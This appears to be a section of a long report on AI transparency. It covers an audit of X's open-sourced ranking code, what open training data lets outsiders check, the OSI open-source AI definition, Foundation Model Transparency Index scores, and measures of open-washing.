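The most thorough study of the code is *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). Bekavac and Mayer examined the original repository after a large update in September 2025, when it had about 615,000 lines of code. They traced each decision backwards from the finished feed to the code and data behind it. They also checked whether the current feed could reach each component, since a release can include code that no longer runs. They then sorted the components into four levels.

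| Level | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and the values it uses | The rule that removes posts over 48 hours old |
| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | The penalty for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow |
| Interface only | A request to another system and the type of answer it returns | Labels for spam or violence from Grok, X's language model |
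| Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra chances of selection |

Bekavac and Mayer illustrate this with a paying user's reply that the system might show to someone who doesn't follow that user. An auditor can confirm that the reply must be less than 48 hours old. They can see that an external model predicts 15 kinds of engagement, but not how. They can also see that the system reduces the score twice, once because the post is a reply and once because the reader doesn't follow its author. With the default values in the code, each reduction multiplies the score by 0.75, which leaves 56% of it. But X can override the defaults, so the real figure may be different. The 30 weights for combining predictions all default to zero, so an auditor can't learn from them what X rewards.

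The audit found 13 places where code that runs depends on a model, list or setting that X didn't release. The missing parts include the ranking model, Grok's instructions and the definitions of its labels. An auditor can therefore see that a "spam" label may lead to a post's removal, but not how spam is defined or how often Grok applies the label wrongly.

Even so, the audit found that the code that runs no longer contained explicit boosts for paying users, but the ranking model still received their subscription status, so paying might still affect reach. Grok could label posts as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X used these labels only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that used them to rank or filter posts. They found code that could record how many posts of each type a particular user saw, although it was off by default. They couldn't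 tell whether X had turned it on, or what else the company did with the records.

The auditors found 36 references to missing settings in old code that the feed no longer used. If they had not checked whether the code was still in use, they would have wrongly reported these references as further dead ends.

Bekavac and Mayer used Anthropic's Claude models to trace connections through the 615,000 lines of code, and verified every claim themselves. Their work weakens the OECD's argument that code may be too complex for disclosure to be useful, at least for researchers. But AI tools can't recover a setting that X left out of the release.

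### The releases of 2026

Bekavac and Mayer didn't analyse the rewritten system that X published in a new repository in January 2026. The new system relied more heavily on a language model similar to Grok. X disclosed less in one respect than it had in 2023, withholding the weights for different kinds of engagement "for security reasons". Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, said in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that researchers had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed.

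X filled some of these gaps on 13 August 2026. According to a TechCrunch report that Slashdot quoted in *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, the new release was 10 to 15 times larger and included the engagement weights and the systems that filter posts. An X executive said outsiders could run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker. Under the new weights, copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026).

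Researchers soon used the published numbers. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* reconstructs the 2023 system to study how misinformation spreads, then tests the new weights from the August release, in which the weight of a reply had fallen from 13.5 to 5. Researchers can use a reconstruction like this to test how a change in the formula would affect what spreads, which they could hardly do without the published numbers. But the results describe a simulation, and the real system may behave differently.

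X also introduced a tool that lets users download a file showing whether the company has put labels on their account or posts that could limit their visibility. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the company as wanting people to find out for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach. For that purpose, a file about their own account is far more useful than the source code.

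Outsiders still can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes, which is the problem in Kroll's lottery example. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the original repository has had only two substantial updates since its release. In July 2026 he promised to publish X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that it matched the running system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such a check would address the problem if the reviewers were independent and repeated it as the system changed.

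### Whether imperfect inspection is better than none

Despite these limits, imperfect inspection may still be better than none, and Bekavac and Mayer offer some support for this. They conclude that the release shows researchers where to look, even though it doesn't show what X's recommender does. For each gap, they list what a researcher would need to request. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers seek non-public data from large platforms, and it is harder for a platform to deflect a request for the value of a named setting than a general request for information about the algorithm.

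John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that X's releases give a "pretense" of transparency because they suggest that outsiders could use them for auditing when they can't. The January release misled some users, who wrote long threads about how to go viral. One thread had more than 350,000 views, but Thickstun said the code didn't support the users' conclusions.

Thickstun's warning is fair, but it applies mainly to how X and its users describe the releases. Bekavac and Mayer's audit and the reconstruction of the 2023 system both show that careful researchers can learn something from partial code. The studies of DeepSeek's models got considerably more from weights. Outsiders probably know more than they would if neither company had published anything.

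The reply is much weaker if a company offers code instead of other access. *Twitter's Transparency Theater*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, recounts that around the time of the 2023 release, Twitter fired its transparency teams and shut down the API that researchers had used to study the platform. Researchers could now read how the system ranked posts, but they had lost one of their main ways to observe the results. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, including one over researchers' access to data.

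## What does open training data add, and why is it usually withheld?

Training data can show outsiders what a model could have learned, whether it was trained on its test questions, and whose writing, pictures and personal details its developer used. Outsiders can't reliably learn any of this from the weights. Most developers of open-weight models keep their data private because publishing it could expose personal information, invite lawsuits or help competitors. Publishing a written summary instead avoids some of these risks, but outsiders then have to trust the developer about much of what they could have checked in the data.

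### What people can find in the data

Researchers who examined DeepSeek's weights found censorship in the models but couldn't tell whether staff had deliberately trained them to censor. With the training data, they could have searched for the examples that caused it.

A team at Georgia Tech did something similar with models from Ai2, a non-profit research institute that publishes its training data. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) reports that Glenn Matlin and a co-author traced the models' ability to reason about social situations to the text that shaped it. Writing with a lot of dialogue about people's relationships had an outsized influence.

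The order of the data also matters to researchers. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how EleutherAI trained the 16 Pythia models of 2023 on the same text in the same order, and saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, during training. *SwaFlow* (2026) does this for a newer type of language model. Its developers trained on a corpus that Ai2 had already published, and released 386 checkpoints along with the order of the data. Anyone can therefore regenerate the text used in a particular training step and see how the model changed around that point.

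Training data can also reveal contamination, where a model scores well on a test partly because it was trained on some of the questions. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report two cases in *Apertus 1.5*, both from their own work on a family of Swiss models. Their training mixture included some questions from LEXam, a legal exam benchmark, so they stopped treating LEXam as an independent test. In another experiment, they excluded a 2026 AIME mathematics competition problem because a training set contained it. A closed developer can run the same checks, but only open data lets other people look for cases the developer missed. Even with open data, a simple text search won't find reworded or translated questions.

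For writers and artists, the main question is often whether a developer used their work. In 2023 the journalist Alex Reisner searched Books3, a collection of pirated books inside the Pile, and identified more than 170,000 titles. Authors could look up their own names. Meta had stated in its paper on the first Llama model that it trained the model on Books3, so the search was relevant to that model too. Five months after that paper, Meta stated in its Llama 2 paper only that the training data was a new mix from publicly available sources.

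People can find personal details in the same way. In 2024 Human Rights Watch examined a tiny sample of LAION-5B, a public list of links to images, and found photos of 170 Brazilian children. Some captions or web addresses included the children's names.

Open data can also show what a developer's promise means in practice. The Apertus team respects robots.txt files, which website owners use to tell automated crawlers what to leave alone, and applies new opt-outs to pages crawled earlier. But for one large collection of images and text, Xu and colleagues had no record of whether some sites had opted out. Keeping only sites with a record would have discarded about 96% of the collection. The team instead removed only sites known to have opted out, which discarded about 2%. Some other image datasets no longer identify the page an image came from, so the team couldn't apply opt-outs by website.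 They disclose these choices in their report, and because the source datasets and processing code are public, website owners can check how the choices affected their pages.

### How OLMoTrace matches answers to training text

OLMoTrace is a tool that shows where phrases in a model's answer appear in its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it for Ai2's OLMo models. For the largest one, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It works in five steps:

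1. The tool finds every passage in the answer that also appears word for word in the training data. It keeps the longest version of each match, and rejects matches that run past the end of a sentence or begin or end partway through a word.
2. It keeps the most distinctive passages. To do this, it multiplies together how common each token in a passage is in the training data, and chooses the passages with the lowest results. These tend to be long or contain unusual words. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, so an answer of 458 tokens yields 23 passages.
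3. It retrieves up to ten excerpts from training documents for each passage, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges passages that overlap and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their wording matches the user's question and the model's answer, and colours the highlighted passages to show which have the most relevant sources.

Reading through the whole collection would make the first step far too slow, so Liu and colleagues built an index that sorts every position in the training data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. To find the longest match for a piece of the answer, the tool looks up where that piece would fall in the index and compares it with the entries on either side. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the matches and retrieving the excerpts took 4.46 seconds on average.

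When a model stated that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in training documents, and the user could follow a link to the original web page. It traced a phrase in a Tolkien-style story to fan fiction about hobbits. It also found a step in a correct answer to an AIME problem, word for word, in the data from the last stage of training. This match makes the correct answer weaker evidence of original reasoning, though it doesn't prove the model had seen the problem.

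Liu and colleagues warn that an OLMoTrace match doesn't mean the document caused the model's answer or supports it. A model may have learned a fact from a thousand pages that each word it differently, and OLMoTrace would find none of them. The documents it finds are often only loosely relevant. Another language model graded their relevance from 0 to 3, and the first document shown for each answer averaged 1.82.

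OLMoTrace has particular trouble with computer code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether the tool could find the source of a piece of code after someone had renamed the variables. It did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it was about 30 to 45 percentage points behind a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name breaks up the match, and the short fragments that remain appear in many unrelated files. A programmer therefore can't rely on OLMoTrace to rule out that a model has copied licensed code.

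### Fully open models in 2025 and 2026

Fully open models, which come with their training code and data, are much rarer than open-weight ones. Several non-profit and academic groups and a few companies still make them.

In June 2025, EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, an 8-terabyte dataset of text that is either in the public domain or under an open licence. They used it to train two small models, called Comma, which performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size.

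Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, promising "full traceability back to training data" (Ai2, *Olmo 3*, 2025). Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post by one of the model's developers, lists what Ai2 published with it: all the training data, the code, intermediate checkpoints, training logs and a technical report. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL developed Apertus with the country's national supercomputing centre. They released the first version in September 2025 and version 1.5, which also processes images and sound, in October 2026.

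Two other releases need less computation to run. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses only 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters at a time. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) announces five models that researchers can study on modest hardware. The smallest takes about a day to train on a single machine with eight processors, so a university lab could repeat the whole process.

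| Release | Parameters | Data and training records published |
|---|---|---|
| Common Pile and Comma, June 2025 | 7 billion | The openly licensed text collection |
| Olmo 3, November 2025 | 7 and 32 billion | All training data, checkpoints and logs |
| Instella-MoE, September 2026 | 16 billion | Data mixtures and checkpoints from each main stage |
| Apertus 1.5, October 2026 | 8 and 70 billion | A list of public datasets with versions and licences, the team's own datasets, and major checkpoints |
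| Olmicro, November 2026 | 275 million to 2.7 billion | Training data and 1,707 checkpoints |

The gap between these models and open-weight ones depends on the task. Xu and colleagues compared models before the training that turns them into chatbots. On reasoning, mathematics and code, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 27B averaged 82.8%, against 67.5% for Olmo 3 32B and 58.3% for Apertus 1.5 70B, even though Qwen was the smallest of the three. On tasks in many languages, Qwen led Apertus by only 1.3 points. Among finished chatbots, the smaller Apertus model followed instructions better than a Qwen model of similar size.

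Qwen3.5 27B is not one of the strongest open-weight models, so the full gap is probably larger. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, scored the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46 on its Intelligence Index in October, although the developer had not yet released the weights. Artificial Analysis's openness page gives no current score for Olmo 3 or the first version of Apertus. The nearest comparison is Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which scores 14. Nvidia shares much of that model's data, but not all of it.

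The whole gap cannot be attributed to open data, because the developers of fully open models have less computing power. The Apertus team trained its larger model on half the planned data to save resources for its next project. Small fully open models do much better against their peers. Ai2 reports that Olmicro 2.7B scored 56.5 on Ai2's tests, almost the same as Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B, after training on less than half as much text. But a team that excludes restrictively licensed material and respects opt-outs has less to train on, and none of these releases shows how much that hurts performance at the scale of the best open-weight models.

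A weaker open model may still help someone understand a commercial chatbot. Stefan Baack argues in the Open Source Initiative's *What should open source AI aspire to be?*, a talk with Kasia Odrozek, that open projects can stand in for closed ones because both collect and filter data in similar ways. The Pile, for example, imitated the training data of OpenAI's GPT-3. Studying an open project can reveal the kinds of decisions developers make, such as which websites to exclude. It can't show what a particular company decided, and the comparison gets weaker as companies train on their own users' conversations or on material they have bought.

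### Does open-source AI have to include the data?

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under the definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose, without asking permission. The developer must release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system. For training data, the developer must provide information detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system."

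That information has to include a full description of the training data, including where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. Developers must also list all the training data that is publicly available or that others can obtain from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get it. They don't have to release data that they can't legally share, but they must describe it.

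OSI's main reason for not requiring developers to release all their training data is that the right to train on data often doesn't include the right to redistribute it. A hospital may be allowed to train a model on patients' records but not to publish them. Copyright law also varies between countries, so sharing a dataset may be legal in one and illegal in another. OSI worried that a strict rule would confine open-source AI to a niche of models trained only on open data. OSI's definition still excludes most models that companies advertise as open. When OSI tested drafts of it, Pythia and OLMo passed, while Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not.

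Critics compare training data to source code, which programmers need in order to study and change a program properly. On this view, a model without its data is like a program that people can run but not read. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, which supports free software projects, objected that the definition doesn't require enough disclosure of training sets for others to reproduce a system. The Free Software Foundation accepted that a developer may have a good moral reason to withhold data such as medical records, and that using the resulting system may be excusable, but it would still call the system non-free.

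Both sides have a point, because they emphasise different freedoms. People who want to modify a model rarely retrain it from scratch, which can cost millions of dollars. They fine-tune the weights instead, which doesn't require the original data. But someone studying why a model is biased, or whether its training data included a test, does need the data, and a description is a poor substitute. The OSI definition is therefore better as a standard for reuse than for transparency, though it still requires much more than most open-weight developers provide. The European Open Source AI Index, which compares releases component by component, criticises Meta for marketing Llama as open source when little of it is open except the weights, "the most inscrutable component".

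The Model Openness Framework sorts models into three classes rather than drawing a single line between open and closed. Each class includes everything in the class below it. Matt White and colleagues published the framework in 2024 through a Linux Foundation project, and OSI drew on its list of components for the definition.

| Class | Main components it adds |
|---|---|
| III: Open Model | Final weights, architecture, evaluation results, technical report, model card and a data card describing the training data |
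| II: Open Tooling | Code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the evaluation data |
| I: Open Science | The training datasets, intermediate checkpoints and a research paper |

Under this system, a developer that documents its data but doesn't release it can reach Class II but not Class I. Readers can see from the class what is missing, even if they disagree on what "open source" means. The components also need open licences, which used to be awkward because software licences weren't written for weights or data. In 2025 the Linux Foundation introduced OpenMDW, a single licence that covers all the components.

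A model's openness can depend on more than its licence and components. Apertus 1.5 has a standard open-source licence and would do well on most measures of openness, but users must accept an acceptable-use policy before they can download it. That policy is in tension with OSI's requirement that people be free to use a system for any purpose.

### LAION-5B

LAION-5B is the best-known example of both the value and the danger of open data. LAION, a German non-profit, released it in March 2022 as a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Anyone training a model on it had to download the images from the original sites. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion.

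In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION's dataset of image links for images of child sexual abuse. LAION had published an estimate of how likely each linked image was to be unsafe, and Thiel used these estimates to decide which images to check. Software compared the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse material, so researchers didn't have to look at them. Thiel also searched for images similar to the matches. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped verify the results. The report, published that December, identified 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008.

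LAION took the dataset offline but couldn't recall existing copies. LAION had been distributing links to illegal images for 21 months, and anyone who had downloaded the full set of images had probably downloaded some of the illegal ones. Thiel advised people with copies to delete them or have them cleaned, and recommended withdrawing models without safety measures that were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

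In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links. It had worked with the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, which keep lists of known abuse material, and removed 2,236 links that matched, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report. People who still had the old version could use the new one to clean it. But matching can only find images that child protection organisations already know about, so the new version may still link to others.

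Thiel could do this work only because the dataset was public. LAION had warned users from the beginning that nobody had reviewed it and that some links led to disturbing content. The warning was accurate, but users couldn't learn from it that the dataset included evidence of crimes, or which links to remove. A company with a private dataset could run the same check without spreading the links. That would be safer if the company did it, but outsiders would have no way of knowing whether it had.

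The problem of unreviewed images remains. The Apertus team also downloads images from lists of links. It blocks some dangerous addresses to protect its supercomputing centre's network, but Xu and colleagues say this is not a comprehensive scan for sexual or violent content. They say they otherwise rely on filtering by the datasets' publishers.

### Would a summary be enough?

The best-known format for describing a dataset is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet describing how they perform and what they are for. A datasheet explains why the dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, what people should use it for and who maintains it. It also states whether people in the data can be identified and whether they consented. The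 EU and California now require many developers to publish a summary of their training data, which can be much shorter than a datasheet.

Whether a summary could replace the training data depends on why the developer withholds the data. Özcan and colleagues accept that privacy and competition can be legitimate reasons for withholding it. Odrozek, in the Open Source Initiative talk, says sharing large training datasets used to be common but is now rare because of legal risks and competitive secrecy.

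Privacy is the strongest reason to withhold training data, and publishing a summary instead mostly addresses it. A developer can say that it trained on a million medical records from three hospitals without identifying any patient. Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold web pages that anyone can already read, but it still applies. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a search tool like OLMoTrace makes personal information in the data easier to find. With only a summary, however, people can't check for themselves whether they are in the data.

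Some communities object to unrestricted release because larger organisations may exploit what they share. Odrozek argues that in such cases openness can mean documenting where data came from, publishing clear rules for its use and letting the people who created it set the terms. The Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing datasets, works this way. This approach to reuse is reasonable, and it can provide some transparency if the rules give independent researchers access to the data.

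Copyright gives developers two reasons to keep training data secret. First, publishing a dataset means distributing copies of other people's work, which may be illegal even where training on it is legal. Developers can avoid this problem by publishing a summary instead. Second, authors who learn that a company used their work may sue. A summary reduces this risk only if it is too vague to be much use to authors, since a list that included Books3 would have been enough to alert them. This second reason deserves much less sympathy, because the secrecy protects the company from the people who have a claim against it. Secrecy doesn't always prevent lawsuits, either. Anthropic never published its training data, but in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors over its use of pirated books.

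Trade secrets are harder to reconcile with a detailed summary of the data. Choosing data takes expensive experiments, and a competitor who reads the final mixture benefits from the results without running them. The Apertus team, for example, added a new source of text only if a small test model improved after training on it. A company could name broad categories, such as web pages and code, without revealing much. But OSI's definition requires enough detail to build an equivalent system, which is what a company protecting its data choices wants to hide. The definition therefore accommodates developers who can't share their data, but not those who would rather keep it secret.

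Even a detailed summary of the training data doesn't let outsiders search for a test question, a photograph or the source of a sentence. A company could let users look up passages from an answer without releasing the dataset, because OLMoTrace works for any model whose provider has the full training data. Some results would show copyrighted or private text, and users would have to trust that the company had indexed everything.

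## Do developers that release weights also disclose more?

Developers that release weights disclose more on average, but most of the difference comes from one company, IBM. Much of the rest consists of technical facts that people could find in the released files. Without IBM, the open developers disclose slightly less than the closed ones about risks, and considerably less about safeguards and how people use their models.

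### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The best evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. The 100 indicators in the 2025 edition are yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model, in three domains:

- Upstream (34 indicators) covers what went into the model, such as data, human labour, computing power and money.
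- Model (30 indicators) covers the model itself, including its design, abilities, risks, safeguards and release.
- Downstream (36 indicators) covers what happens after release, including who uses the model, what the company forbids and how it handles incidents.

A company gets a point for disclosing something, whatever the disclosure reveals. Publishing the carbon emissions from training earns the same point whether they were high or low.

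Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on the flagship models they had in May 2025. Seven agreed. The researchers compiled reports for another six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could reply to its draft scores, and these exchanges raised the final scores by 9.7 points on average.

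The Index covers only companies, so it leaves out non-profit and academic developers such as Ai2 and the Apertus team. The open developers it covers release their weights, but only IBM also released code that lets others train and run the model. The Index therefore provides very little evidence about fully open models.

### The scores in December 2025

The 13 companies averaged 40.7 points, down from 58 in 2024. The table combines scores from Wan and colleagues' paper with those on the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

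| Company and model | Weights | Who wrote the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | 95 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Closed | Researchers | 46 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Closed | Company | 35 |
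| DeepSeek, R1 | Open | Researchers | 32 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Open | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Open | Researchers | 26 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | Closed | Researchers | 18 |
| Midjourney, V7 | Closed | Researchers | 14 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Closed | Researchers | 14 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that openness correlates with transparency but isn't sufficient for it. The averages support them:

- Open: (95 + 66 + 32 + 31 + 26) ÷ 5 = 50.0
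- Closed: (72 + 46 + 41 + 39 + 35 + 18 + 14 + 14) ÷ 8 = 34.9
- Open without IBM: (66 + 32 + 31 + 26) ÷ 4 = 38.8

IBM accounts for about three-quarters of the 15-point gap. The correlation between open weights and score is 0.32 with IBM and 0.10 without it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The median score is actually lower for open developers (32) than for closed ones (37).

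Dropping the highest-scoring company from only the open group is a harsh test. If Writer, the highest-scoring closed developer, is dropped too, the closed average falls to 29.6 and the open developers lead by nine points. But the result is fragile, because it changes this much when one or two companies are removed. Five companies picked at random from the 13 would average 50 or more about 15% of the time, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

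The scores are better evidence that a developer can release its weights and still disclose little. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which Wan and colleagues call arguably the most prominent open developers of 2025, all scored in the bottom half. In Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers warn against assuming that a company with open weights will be transparent about its practices or its effects on society.

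### Which facts the open developers disclose

Stanford CRFM reports that the open developers outscored the closed ones in all three domains. But in the paper's breakdown by topic, which covers 33 of the 36 downstream indicators, the closed developers averaged slightly higher on those indicators, with 16.4 points against 15.8. The two groups therefore score about the same on what happens after release, and the open developers' lead comes from the other two domains.

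The topic scores show the difference more clearly. These averages, calculated from the same breakdown, give the share of indicators that each group met.

| Topic | Open | Open without IBM | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 80% | 75% | 13% |
| How the company acquired its data | 52% | 40% | 18% |
| Computing power and energy | 40% | 25% | 17% |
| Risks | 40% | 25% | 28% |
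| Safeguards in the model | 32% | 20% | 40% |
| Monitoring after release | 40% | 25% | 45% |
| Usage data | 20% | 5% | 28% |

The gap is by far the largest in the first row, which covers the model's size, its architecture, the models it derives from and the computing power needed to run it. All five open developers met at least three of these four indicators, while six of the eight closed developers met none. People who download a model can see its size and much of its architecture, so open developers would achieve little by withholding these facts.

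Without the four indicators in the first row and the point for releasing weights, the open developers other than IBM average 34.8 and the closed ones 34.4. The facts those four indicators cover are still useful, since researchers need to know a model's architecture and most closed developers keep it secret. But the similar averages suggest that open release mainly brings the disclosures that come with the files, and that companies which release weights don't disclose noticeably more about other things.

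Data is a partial exception, because weights don't reveal where a company got its training text. But the open developers' lead on data comes mostly from IBM, which met all 12 indicators on acquiring data, and AI21 Labs, which met 11. Meta met four, as did Google, whose model is closed. DeepSeek and Alibaba met two each.

### Business customers and self-written reports

Who a company sells to predicts its score better than whether it releases weights. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68, and the other nine averaged 28.6. Both of the open developers with high scores are in the first group. Among the other nine companies, the three open developers averaged 29.7 and the six closed ones averaged 28.

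Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more use for disclosure. A bank that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it may want to know what data the model learned from and how the developer tested it. Someone choosing a chatbot to plan a holiday is less likely to consider these things. This explanation is plausible, though Amazon also sells to businesses and scored only 39.

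How the researchers gathered information also matters. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. A company writing its own report can include unpublished information, such as its organisational chart, that a search of public documents would not find. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports scored any points.

Companies that agree to write reports are probably more willing to disclose information in general. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that depend on something already public, such as terms of use. The companies that wrote reports met 4.6 of these on average and the others met 3.5, a much smaller difference than in the full scores.

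This could partly excuse DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose reports the researchers wrote, but not Meta, which wrote its own and scored 31. It also doesn't explain the gap between open and closed developers very well, because three of the five open developers and four of the eight closed ones wrote their own reports.

### How the scores changed from 2023 to 2025

The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, scored ten companies on public information that the researchers gathered. The average score was 37. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Meta's Llama 2 scored highest, at 54. Three of the four companies well above average (Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI) had open models. The fourth was OpenAI.

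For the second edition, published in May 2024, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. The average score rose to 58 and the top score to 85. Much of the improvement came from the new method, because companies used their reports to disclose new information about 16.6 indicators on average. Open developers still scored higher, but by less than in 2023.

The fall to 40.7 in 2025 is also hard to interpret. Wan and colleagues made some indicators stricter, kept only nine of the original 100 unchanged, and added four companies that all scored poorly. But seven of the nine companies assessed in both years scored lower in 2025, and some stopped disclosing facts they had published before. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, and AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation and energy it used to train its model. Neither company disclosed this information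 in 2025, when the Index assessed AI21 Labs' open-weight Jamba.

Meta's record is the most useful for separating openness from transparency. Its flagship model had open weights in every edition, yet the company's score rose from 54 to 60 and then fell to 31. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. In 2024 it disclosed the type and number of processors it had used, but in 2025 it disclosed only the type and the total hours of processing. A change in release policy can't explain the fall in its score, though the stricter indicators may explain some of it.

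Mistral's record fits the idea that openness and transparency go together. Its score fell from 55 to 18 when the Index switched from assessing the open-weight Mistral 7B to the closed Medium 3, and it met none of the upstream indicators in 2025. But Mistral also stopped writing its own report that year, so closing the model may not be the main reason its score fell.

The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats that edition's finding that transparency declined. The scores are now a year old and describe models that developers have since replaced, so they are better evidence about the link between openness and disclosure than about how any company behaves today.

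### Measuring open-washing

A company can also gain a reputation for openness while withholding most of what the word suggests, a practice known as open-washing. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, measured how common this was among 40 text generators and six image generators that their makers described as open. They scored each system on 14 features, such as its training data, code, weights, documentation and licence, giving one point for an open feature, half a point for a partly open one and nothing for a closed one.

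Three models from research projects (OLMo, BloomZ and AmberChat) were close to fully open. For roughly the bottom third of the text generators, developers shared the weights and little else. Some of these models were barely more open than ChatGPT, which the researchers included as a closed reference point. The models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral all ranked low.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse compare BloomZ with Llama 2, which Meta also called open source. BloomZ's developers published the code for training and fine-tuning it and documented the data for both. They also published peer-reviewed papers, including one estimating the carbon footprint of training. Meta shared code for running Llama 2 but not for training it. It said it had fine-tuned the model on over a million human judgements comparing pairs of answers, but didn't release those judgements.

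How common openness seems depends on which features are used to judge it. Almost half of the text generators would count as open if available weights were enough, but only a handful would if people also expected the fine-tuning data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse therefore consider judging openness by a single feature one of the most effective methods of open-washing. They compare it to fair-trade coffee, where large companies adopted the label and then weakened its standard.

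Their project has become the European Open Source AI Index, which a small team at Radboud University in the Netherlands maintains. It still has 14 criteria:

- Availability: the data and weights of the base model, the data and weights of the version people use, and the training code.
- Documentation: descriptions of the code and hardware, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card and a datasheet.
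- Access: a packaged release, an unrestricted API, and open-source licences covering the whole project.

In August 2026 the European Open Source AI Index listed 123 systems, apparently from most to least open. YuLan-Mini, from Renmin University of China's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, came first, followed by Apertus, BloomZ and OLMo. Systems from the open developers in the Stanford study ranked much lower. DeepSeek R1 was 66th, IBM's Granite 71st, Llama 4 86th, AI21's Jamba 87th and Alibaba's Qwen 118th. Lumo, an assistant from the privacy company Proton, came last, and the index's editors accuse Proton of setting a record in open-washing.

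IBM and DeepSeek are therefore close together on the European list but 63 points apart in the Stanford study. The European index lists a newer version of Granite, which may explain a little of this discrepancy. A more important reason is that the two indexes cover different topics. IBM earned many of its Stanford points on risk tests, incidents, internal oversight and how many people use a model, and none of the European criteria directly concerns these topics. IBM also got a point for letting third parties such as auditors see its training data, although that access gives the public nothing to download.

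Openness and disclosure still go together for Apertus and OLMo, which are at the top of the European list. The Stanford study includes neither model. Developers that release everything probably tell the public more about how they built their models, though developers that release only weights often don't.

### What a release cannot reveal

Weights record the results of training, not what happened afterwards or inside the company.

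Usage is the clearest example of what released weights don't reveal. A copy of Llama doesn't show how many other people run the model or what they use it for. Meta can't fully tell either, because people who download the weights run them on their own machines. Open release can therefore reduce how much anyone knows about usage. A company with a closed model can see every request to its servers, and Anthropic has published an analysis of a million conversations with Claude.

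A company can get a point on the Index by explaining that it lacks certain information and naming who has it. IBM, for example, says that it often doesn't know how its customers use its models. But DeepSeek and Alibaba also run their own apps and APIs, so they must have some usage records. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta met none of the five indicators on usage data. No company, whether or not it releases weights, published detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model.

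Outsiders also can't learn about incidents from the weights. They can discover that a model will help write a scam, but not whether anyone has used it for one or what the developer did when it found out. DeepSeek and Alibaba met none of the seven indicators on monitoring after release, which include reporting misuse and security incidents.

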